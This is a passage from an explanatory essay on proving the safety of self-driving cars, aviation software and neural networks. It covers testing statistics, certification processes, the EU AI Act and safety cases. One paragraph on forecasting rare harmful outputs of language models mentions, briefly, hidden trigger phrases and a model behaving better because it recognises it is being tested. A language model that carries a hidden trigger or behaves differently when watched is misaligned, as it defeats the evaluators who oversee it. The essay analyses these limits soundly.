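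The record is weaker evidence about deaths, because Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to count them separately from serious injuries. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths and uses a national death rate that includes freeways and motorcycles. The combined total of deaths and serious injuries is only about 3, so the cars cannot have been in many fatal crashes of the kind Waymo counts. This is encouraging, but it does not provide an estimate of the death rate.

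The record shows almost nothing about fleet-wide failure. If a fleet has operated for six years without a disaster, the failure-free formula rules out, with 95% confidence, only yearly disaster probabilities above 39%.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before driverless taxis. To show by testing that a flight-control program meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, they would need to run it for three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years on a single test rig.

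Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot measure reliability at the level needed when lives depend on the software. They also examined two ways around the problem.

One approach is to predict a program's future reliability from its past improvement. Engineers record how long the program runs between failures as they fix its bugs, fit a curve to the lengthening gaps and extend it. Butler and Finelli found that this still requires far too much testing. A curve fitted to bugs that appear every few hundred hours is little help in predicting one that appears once in a billion hours.

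Redundancy lets engineers avoid billions of hours of testing only if they know that the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose two teams each write their own version of the program, and the aircraft is in danger only if both versions fail in the same hour. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 billion hours. Testing each version would take only 300,000 hours. But programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so the failures may not be independent. To prove that joint failures are rare enough, the engineers would have to test the two versions together for three billion hours.

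Bev Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini on the same limit. It also notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, yet accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

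None of this shows that the software is dangerous, since a program may be extremely reliable even if testing can't prove it. The arguments also apply less strongly to cars. At 25 miles per hour, human driving results in about one death per 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times aviation's limit. A large robotaxi fleet can collect relevant evidence within years, but only by carrying the public.

The system also has to stay the same throughout the test, because the formula assumes that *R* is the same on every mile, and a software update can change *R*. On a strict view, each update resets the count of clean miles to zero. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and updates its software monthly, each version drives about 17 million miles, a sixteenth of what the death test requires.

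Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions. It argues that splitting them would leave too few for reliable comparisons, and that researchers have long pooled different makers' versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out whether the programme as a whole has reduced crashes, but it gives weaker evidence about the version on the road today. If an update only improves how the car parks, most of the earlier evidence probably still applies. But even a small change can introduce a severe fault, and data from miles driven before the update cannot reveal it.

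### Getting more from fewer tests

Kalra and Paddock suggested supplementing road tests with simulation, among other methods. A simulator can run many cars at once and repeat a dangerous moment without hurting anybody. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

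These results suggest that Waymo's cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. We can learn little from them about deaths that only a machine would cause, because every scenario was based on a human driver's crash. Simulators in general have a similar weakness. If Cruise's simulator had not included an articulated bus, a billion simulated miles would not have shown that the car misjudged where such a bus ends.

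Testers can also concentrate on the situations most likely to cause trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another car cuts in sharply on a wet road once in 100,000 miles, and the self-driving car hits it one time in 1,000. That is one crash per 100 million miles. Showing that the rate is no higher would take 300 million miles of ordinary driving without such a crash, but only about 3,000 crash-free trials if testers stage the cut-in. The testers then multiply the failure rate in the trials by how often the situation occurs on real roads.

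This method greatly reduces the testing needed, but it assumes that the tester knows how often cut-ins happen and has listed every dangerous situation. If cut-ins happen ten times as often as the tester thinks, the rate of crashes from them is ten times the estimate. The trials also cover only cut-ins on wet roads, and a tester who ran similar trials for a thousand other situations could still miss one that nobody had listed.

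Automated search can help testers find situations in which a self-driving car crashes. A program varies the weather, traffic and timing in a simulator, keeping whatever changes bring the car closer to a crash, until it finds one. This is often much quicker than random testing and gives engineers a specific failure to fix. But because the search deliberately picks unusual cases, the number of crashes it finds is not an estimate of how often the car would crash in normal driving. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the car may be safe or the search may be poor.

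Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible failure rate, based on what people already have reason to believe, and adjust it as test results arrive. The panel in the disaster example gave an 80% chance that the yearly disaster probability was 0.001 and a 20% chance that it was 0.05. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 60% if the higher figure is right and 99% if the lower one is. After ten such years, the panel should therefore cut the chance of the higher figure from 20% to about 13%. The average yearly disaster probability then falls from 0.0108 to about 0.0074, just below the break-even figure of 0.008, so the regulator should approve.

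Ten years are enough to change the decision, although the failure-free test would require 373. But the result depends heavily on the panel's initial guess. If the panel had put the chance of the higher figure at 30%, the average after ten years without a failure would be about 0.011, and the regulator should still refuse. Bayesian methods are useful when the starting probabilities come from solid evidence, such as the record of very similar systems. If they come from the developer's confidence in its own product, the result mostly reflects that confidence.

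Developers may test a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, on thousands of prompts before release, while users later send billions. Some researchers therefore extrapolate from small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues (2025), estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, instead of only recording whether it did. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest one rises in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts grows. The paper extends that trend to predict the highest probability in samples up to about a thousand times larger.

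This forecasting method uses information from prompts that never produced a harmful answer during testing, which a simple count of failures would ignore. But extending the forecast from 10,000 prompts a thousandfold reaches only 10 million, well short of billions. The method also assumes that the trend continues, and a failure with a separate cause, such as a hidden trigger phrase, might not affect the trend until somebody typed the phrase. The forecast of failures would be too low if a model behaved better because it recognised the test.

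### A certificate for neural networks

Most modern learned systems have a neural network as their trained component. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate that would put a numerical limit on how often such a network fails. They criticize laws such as the European Union's AI Act for requiring developers to control risk without specifying how much is acceptable or how to measure it.

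Their procedure begins with a public decision. A regulator sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the network must withstand. For the camera network in an automatic braking system, these might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The developer then tests the network as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of pictures that the network labels correctly, such as pictures of pedestrians.
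2. Make many slightly disturbed copies of each picture, and record the highest score the network gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong label's score would be high enough to count as a failure.
5. Average the results over all the pictures and add a margin for sampling error.

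The network passes if the final figure is no higher than the regulator's limit. The developer doesn't have to reveal how the network works, and an outside body can repeat the test. After an update, the tester can run the same procedure on the new version.

The procedure tests whether the network's correct answers stay correct when the pictures are disturbed. Step 1 leaves out pictures that the network already gets wrong, so a pedestrian it misses in perfect conditions does not count against it. A regulator would have to measure such errors separately.

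The bell curve in steps 3 and 4 is the weakest part of the method when failures are rare. Suppose a wrong label's scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score of 0.5 counts as a failure. That score is six standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve, scores that high occur about once in a billion times. Testing a thousand disturbed copies could therefore appear to establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate. But suppose one copy in 10,000 has a pattern of glare that hides the pedestrian completely. A sample of 1,000 would miss that pattern about 90% of the time, and its scores could still fit a bell curve. The true failure rate would then be about 100,000 times the calculated one.

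Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system. They also checked their method against exact calculations. On small aviation networks of about 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of the true values. In a test with spelling errors in text, where the scores did not follow a normal distribution, it estimated 94.44% robustness against a true value of 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for a system that fails about 5% of the time, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a one-in-a-billion failure rate, so these checks offer little support for the method at the level the braking example requires.

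The margin in step 5 causes another problem, because a very small margin requires a very large sample. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. Levy and Perl give the example of a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence. They note that the formula gives the required sample size in advance, but they do not state it. It is about 2.3 billion billion pictures, which would take some 73,000 years to test at a million pictures a second. Levy and Perl accept that the formula is very conservative and that using it might mean rejecting networks that are safe enough. A margin of one in 1,000 needs about 2.3 million pictures, which is practical, so the certificate could be useful for much more common failures.

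The braking example also borrows aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, while the test measures failures per disturbed picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. Most single errors would do no harm because the system can correct itself on the next picture, so converting one rate into the other requires a model of when errors add up to a missed pedestrian. The example only illustrates the procedure, and Levy and Perl do not report a certified failure rate for a real braking system.

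If the scores still do not follow a normal distribution after step 3, the proposed remedy is to certify a narrower range of disturbances or check every possible case. Checking every case is impractical for large networks. Narrowing the range is honest if the certificate clearly states what it leaves out, but a developer could certify the conditions in which the network is easiest to measure rather than those in which it is most dangerous. The certificate also does not cover unfamiliar inputs, such as a kind of weather outside the agreed range.

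Finally, Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attack. They treat disturbances as random accidents, as aviation engineers treat component failures. A random scratch on a lens is very unlikely to produce the one pattern in a billion that makes the network miss a pedestrian, but an attacker can search for that pattern and then use it on every car that runs the same network. A very low failure rate under random disturbance is therefore little protection against someone trying to cause a failure.

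## Certifying how a system was built

When nobody can measure how often a system fails, a regulator can still inspect how engineers specified, built and checked it. Aviation regulators have worked this way for decades. The method assumes the designer can explain every part of the design, which nobody can do for a trained neural network.

### From a hazard to a line of code

Engineers begin by listing how an aircraft's systems could fail and classifying each failure by its worst likely effect. The class determines the maximum probability allowed for that failure. It also sets a software assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check any code that could cause the failure.

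| Effect of the failure | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Software level | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | Every condition that can change a decision |
| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major: injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement in the code |
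| Minor: slight inconvenience or extra work | 1 in 1,000 | D | No set share of the code |
| None | No limit | E | Nothing |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which allows each one to occur once per billion hours. European regulators acknowledge in their guidance that the number 100 is arbitrary. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is.

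Engineers can check whether a hydraulic pump meets its failure-rate limit by looking up how often such pumps break. Software has no such rate to look up, because it doesn't wear out and its failures come from design mistakes. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, instead sets objectives for how the software is developed. Level A, the strictest, has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them, while Level D has 26 objectives in total.

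Most of these tasks serve to connect each requirement to the code. Suppose the hazard is that a faulty sensor makes the aircraft dive:

1. The aircraft's designers require that no single faulty sensor can push the nose down.
2. System engineers turn this into something more precise: compare two sensors, and switch the function off if they disagree by more than a set amount.
3. A programmer writes the lines that make the comparison.
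4. A tester feeds in readings that disagree and confirms that the function switches off.
5. A reviewer checks that every requirement has code and a test, and that every line of code has a requirement.

The second half of step 5 finds code that no requirement calls for. If the tests cover every requirement and some lines still never run, either a requirement is missing or those lines shouldn't be there.

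DO-178C states that a software level does not imply any particular failure rate. Aviation therefore sets a numerical limit on how often a hazard may occur, but relies on a development process that nobody has shown to meet that limit. The best evidence for the process is that airliners have depended on software built this way since the 1980s, and accidents traced to coding errors are very rare. Pilots, backup systems and thorough crash investigations also contributed to that record, and nobody can say how much of it is due to the process.

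### A correct program with an unsafe specification

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was much too high. MCAS was hand-written software that broadly did what Boeing had specified, but the specification let it act on one sensor and start again after the pilots had corrected it.

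Boeing made its mistake at the first step, classifying the hazard. It rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and counteract the problem within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the many other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. A congressional investigation later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. If Boeing had rated the hazard catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited relying on one sensor. With the lower rating, engineers could carry out every later step correctly and still produce a dangerous aircraft.

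Boeing also did much of the checking itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on the agency's behalf, since the manufacturer has far more engineers who know the design. During development, Boeing had raised the most that MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and some of the responsible FAA officials did not know about the change. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

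A more independent reviewer would have had a better chance of catching the error but might still have missed it, because the assumption about pilots' reactions was standard in the industry. A faulty Airbus specification also passed review. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found that the method its computers used to filter sensor readings could not handle false spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

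The 737 MAX is therefore good evidence that tracing requirements to code cannot correct a bad requirement, but it gives little reason to reject tracing. Boeing was able to write better requirements. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. But nobody can write an equivalent list of requirements for a self-driving car that has to drive safely in a city.

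### Weights that nobody wrote

With a neural network, even a good requirement cannot be traced to the code. A network turns its inputs into an output by multiplying them by thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, and adding up the results in stages. Training sets the weights. If a weight is 0.0371, no engineer chose that value and no requirement explains it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) acknowledges that designers cannot trace such weights to higher-level requirements, and that existing guidance for software and complex hardware is inadequate for learned systems.

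Measuring which code the tests have exercised stops being informative too. In ordinary software, a test that never reaches a branch leaves that branch visibly unchecked. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. (They work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, all of which would benefit from a workable route to approval.)

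Engineers also normally go through a design part by part, asking how each could fail and what would happen next. The FAA concedes that they may not be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. It considers the hardest task to be showing *innocuity*, meaning that the system does nothing unacceptable beyond what its designers intended. The backward check in step 5 solves this problem for ordinary code.

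The program that runs the network on the aircraft's computer is conventional software, so engineers can still trace and test it as usual. They could show to the highest standard that the computer multiplies the specified numbers in the specified order, but this wouldn't tell them whether those numbers are right.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to fill the gap with *learning assurance*, which applies the same discipline to data and training. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, a developer must:

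- define the conditions in which the network will work, and set requirements for the data, including completeness and correct labelling;
- record how each version of the network was produced, from raw data to final weights;
- test the network on separate data that reflect real operations;
- put a numerical bound on how much worse it might perform on new inputs;
- show that moving it to the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behaviour.

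Certifying how a system was built would probably prevent some failures. A requirement that the training data cover every type of bus in San Francisco might have exposed the gap that led a Cruise car to hit an articulated bus, but whoever wrote the list would have had to think of articulated buses. Documentation of the data also shows only what the network had the chance to learn, which may differ from what it did learn. Waymo's cars stopped correctly for school buses and then drove on, so the problem was probably subtler than a lack of school bus pictures.

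The numerical bound would be the most valuable item on the list if it were tight, but for large networks theory usually gives bounds too loose to be useful. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

### What a proof can cover

*Formal verification* can sometimes give stronger assurance than testing, since it proves that a program has some property for every input in a stated range, including inputs that would turn up once in a billion hours. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) argues that such proofs are still hard to use on deep networks, because the networks contain so many intermediate calculations, few of which correspond to anything an engineer could name.

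The best-known success involves ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its original version looks up the answer in a table of about two gigabytes, which is large for an aircraft computer. Researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, to give nearly the same answers using only a few megabytes. The networks take inputs such as distance, direction and speed, and score five possible instructions, including a strong left turn and no turn.

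In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford checked these networks with a program called Reluplex. They tested, for example, whether the score for "no turn" always stays within a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They proved that it does for most of the networks, but ran out of time on a few. They also proved several other properties, and found an input for which one network violated the property they were checking. Engineers can use such inputs to correct the network.

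Checking these networks is slow because each neuron either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are passing numbers on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and doubling the number of neurons squares that. Reluplex rules out huge groups of combinations at once, but it still needed more than a day to check some properties of a single network. Katz and colleagues also proved the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

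Network size is less of a barrier than it was in 2017. Newer programs finish many of the same checks in seconds and can handle far larger networks if the question is narrow, such as whether slightly changing the brightness of one picture can change its label. A harder problem is stating what to prove. "The other aircraft is more than ten kilometres away" is a condition on one number, but nobody can specify the combinations of millions of pixels that show a pedestrian, which is largely why the network is needed.

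A proof also takes its inputs as given. A proof that MCAS lowered the nose whenever the sensor reading was too high would have held on both fatal flights, even though the sensor was wrong. The ACAS Xu proofs cover the advice given at one instant, so showing that the drone avoids a collision also requires a model of how both aircraft move over the following seconds. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT showed that rounding errors can make a network misbehave on inputs for which a verification program had declared it safe, because the program assumed exact arithmetic.

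Proof is still the only method discussed so far that can completely rule out a rare failure mode, at least within the model. A regulator could reasonably demand it for a small controller with a few well-understood inputs, but for a car's camera network it can support only a few narrow claims.

### Aviation's rules in 2026

So far, regulators have kept learned systems out of the most safety-critical jobs in aircraft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only applications in which no learned component needs level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. The network must also be trained on labelled examples before it is installed. The FAA likewise distinguishes systems that have finished training from those that keep learning in flight, and treats those that keep learning as a research topic.

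The FAA works case by case, and in one project it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes. The software is level D and the pilot makes the decision, so a bad suggestion does little harm. Starting with such systems is sensible, because the FAA and the company can learn what evidence is useful without endangering anyone. But level D requires much less evidence than level A, and a long record of harmless altitude suggestions would be weak evidence that a network could land the aircraft safely. In 2024 the FAA thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or 2027 at the earliest.

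EASA is writing general rules first. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had still not responded in September and plans a second proposal with requirements for particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA also published draft guidance on more ambitious systems, which covers operations with no human present and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

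Both agencies are waiting for a joint standard on machine learning from SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry. Their committee dates from 2019, and its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why existing standards cannot reliably be used for AI. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the joint standard, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning due in mid-2027.

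Seven years is a long time to spend writing a standard, but in aviation the delay causes few deaths, because airliners are already extremely safe without neural networks at the controls. Waiting is harder to justify on the roads, since human driving is far deadlier than flying. No one knows how to build a self-driving car without learned perception, so a road regulator that adopted EASA's present limit would in effect ban self-driving cars.

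### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 extends process-based checking to much of the economy. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside check under EU law, as many medical devices do. The second is AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, policing, and safety components in road traffic management and the supply of water, gas and electricity.

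Most of the EU AI Act's rules don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, because these have their own approval laws. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. That is why the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act.

For the systems it covers directly, the Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The system must keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's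 accuracy in the instructions for use.

None of these provisions sets a tolerable failure rate. The closest they come is requiring the system to be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose, but the provider defines them. Levy and Perl criticize this gap. The drafters had a reason for leaving it, since no single number could suit both a program that sorts job applications and one that controls water pressure. But technical standards could set different limits for different uses, so this reason doesn't justify having no limits.

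Testing could not verify such a limit for rare disasters, but aviation's experience suggests that it would still be useful. To meet the one-in-a-billion figure and the rule against single failures, designers have to add a second sensor or a backup computer long before anyone measures a failure rate. A provider that only has to find its own remaining risk "acceptable" faces much less pressure to add such backups.

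Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Who carries it out depends on the system:

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AI in products that already need an outside check | The outside body that checks the product |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise an outside body |
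| Other listed uses, including hiring, policing and critical infrastructure | The provider |

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as a determination by an independent body. By that definition, most of the listed uses will never undergo certification. Self-assessment seems tolerable for a hiring tool, whose errors are serious but mostly affect one person at a time. It is much harder to defend for a safety component in an electricity grid, where one failure could affect millions of people at once. Boeing's employees at least answered to an agency that could take back the work before the aircraft flew, whereas no authority has to examine a self-assessed system before it goes into use.

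The Act's preamble defends limiting outside checks, at least initially, because the bodies that would carry them out have limited experience. That is reasonable, since an inspector who doesn't understand neural networks adds cost but little safety. Authorities can also demand the provider's documents later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The threat of a fine may persuade a provider to do its assessment honestly, but it doesn't help when the provider honestly misjudges a hazard, as Boeing may have done with MCAS.

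These duties are not yet in force. The Act originally applied them to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems on the market before the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so the delay also means more systems will avoid assessment.

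Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the matching part of the Act, while a provider with no standard to follow has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish by April 2025. They missed that date, and their first draft, on quality management, reached public comment only in October 2025. Quality management concerns how a company organises its work, so even the finished standard would leave the provider to decide how often its system may fail.

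## Safety cases written by developers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer usually writes it, and a regulator or outside assessor decides whether it is convincing. Otherwise, a company can complete every step of a required process without having to explain why its product is safe enough.

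### An argument about road works

The developer starts a safety case with a top claim and splits it into subclaims that would together establish it, then splits these further until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. The developer also states the argument's assumptions and, in a good safety case, records the remaining doubts. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses rectangles for claims and circles for evidence, so readers can see which claims lack support.

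Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars create no unreasonable risk when they meet road works in their *operating domain*, the places and conditions they are designed for. A short safety case might look like this:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car recognises road works in time to stop | Recorded and staged lane closures | Crews set out cones and signs correctly | Cones fall over |
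| It then stays out of the closed area | Simulator and track tests | Staying out never conflicts with avoiding another hazard | On a freeway it might |
| If unsure, it stops somewhere safe | Track tests with covered sensors | The car can tell when it is unsure | It may be confident and wrong |
| It does all this in layouts nobody has tested | A few odd closures met in service | Untested layouts resemble tested ones | Nobody knows how many kinds exist |
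| If one car enters a closed area, the company stops the others in time | Drills | Somebody notices the first car | Many cars could meet the same layout within an hour |

The top claim needs all five subclaims, so nobody should be more confident in it than in the weakest of them. The weakest here is the one about untested layouts, which may also account for most of the danger. As an invented example, suppose one site in 1,000 has an unusual layout, and the car enters the closed area at one in a million ordinary sites but at one in 100 unusual ones. Over a million sites, it would intrude about once at ordinary sites and ten times at unusual ones. A company with 10,000 recorded encounters would have seen only about ten unusual layouts. Even if the car handled all ten correctly, the company could rule out only a failure rate above 26% at such sites, with 95% confidence.

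The company could add hundreds of pages about ordinary road works without making this subclaim any stronger. But splitting the argument into subclaims makes the gap in the evidence easy to see, while a single claim that the car handles road works, backed by 10,000 successes, would hide it.

### From reactors to robotaxis

Feakins and colleagues trace safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted them after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Since 1992, British law has required operators to write a safety case for each installation, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has to accept it before the installation can operate. Railways followed in 1994. At first Railtrack, which owned the tracks, accepted the train operators' safety cases, and HSE later took over. In 2006 Britain replaced railway safety cases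 with certificates that depend on how a company manages safety.

No accident on a British offshore installation since Piper Alpha has killed nearly as many people. Safety cases may have helped, but operators also improved their equipment and a new regulator took over, so nobody can say how much. Engineers have also studied the main hazards of oil platforms for decades, and platforms change slowly, whereas a robotaxi's software can change every month.

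UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, adapted the method for self-driving vehicles. It requires a safety case for the whole product, including the trained parts, and lists many hazards and common mistakes that the developer must address or justify not addressing. It does not set a tolerable crash rate.

The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026, built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted a parallel UN Regulation in the same week. The January draft of the rules supplied the top claim: the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's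 *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Under the global regulation, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises it, a manufacturer must:

- document a safety case for the entire driving task;
- run a safety management system, which UN News (2026) says auditors must check;
- test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads;
- monitor the vehicles after sale and report problems.

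*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft global regulation relies on this kind of assurance instead of explicit performance figures. The regulation takes effect in a country only once that country puts it into its own rules.

In the United States, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system before it is sold or imported. According to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, the safety case would have to cover the hardware, software, operating domain, hazard analysis and cybersecurity, and the government would have until 30 September 2027 to write the detailed rule. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that a House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February, after its Democratic co-sponsor withdrew her support. A separate bill, which would create the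 first federal framework for autonomous trucks and buses, passed committee by 62 votes to 2 in May. In mid-June, Holland & Knight (2026) still considered it uncertain whether the House committee responsible for the broader bill would reach agreement.

The SELF DRIVE Act would require companies to write safety cases for autonomous vehicles. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that OOIDA, an association of independent truckers, objects that nobody in government would have to verify a safety case before deployment. The bill would also override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). California already makes companies submit safety cases to an agency that can refuse them a permit. If the final law removed that power, companies might face less scrutiny than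 they do now.

### The Nimrod safety case

People who write safety cases usually work for a company that wants its system to be judged safe. They can easily start from that conclusion and collect whatever supports it, citing tests that went well and not commissioning tests that might go badly.

Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft and all 14 people on board over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, when a fire broke out after air-to-air refuelling. The official investigation, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), examined a safety case that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished 18 months before the fire. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, but it missed the fire risk created by a hot-air duct and the refuelling equipment. According to the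 summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

He blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence, because 30 years without such a fire show, with 95% confidence, only that the whole fleet's chance of one was below about 10% a year. The air force had also added air-to-air refuelling in 1982, so the earliest years did not test it. A robotaxi company could easily make the same mistake by relying on a long, clean record after a software update.

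BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" (unresolved) while giving the ministry the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to provide independent advice but failed to ask the questions that would have exposed this.

Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish safety cases. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he attacked a culture of "paper safety", in which documents were long and obscure, audits checked only the process, and the people who operated the aircraft had too little input. He had proposed calling the documents "Risk Cases" so that authors would look for danger. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the UK MAA's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The government also created an independent regulator for military air safety in 2010, which probably did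 more good than a new name would have.

The Nimrod disaster shows that a long, expensive safety case with an outside adviser can miss the most important hazard. It does not show how often safety cases fail, because investigators study the ones that missed a fatal hazard, and there is no inquiry when a safety case leads an engineer to fix one.

### Making the author look for trouble

It makes more sense to let developers write the safety case and pay somebody else to attack it than to outsource the writing. People who build and run a system know things about it that an outside author would miss. Haddon-Cave criticised the ministry for outsourcing the Nimrod work, and his principles for better safety cases, listed in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, include making them "home-grown".

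A reviewer has more to check if the author must list *defeaters*, facts that would make a claim false. In the road works example, a lorry might hide the first few cones, or a worker might wave the car into the closed lane on purpose. The author must rule out each defeater with evidence or mark it as unresolved, and the reviewer can add more. This makes it harder to collect only favourable results, but a developer can still fill the list with defeaters that are easy to dismiss.

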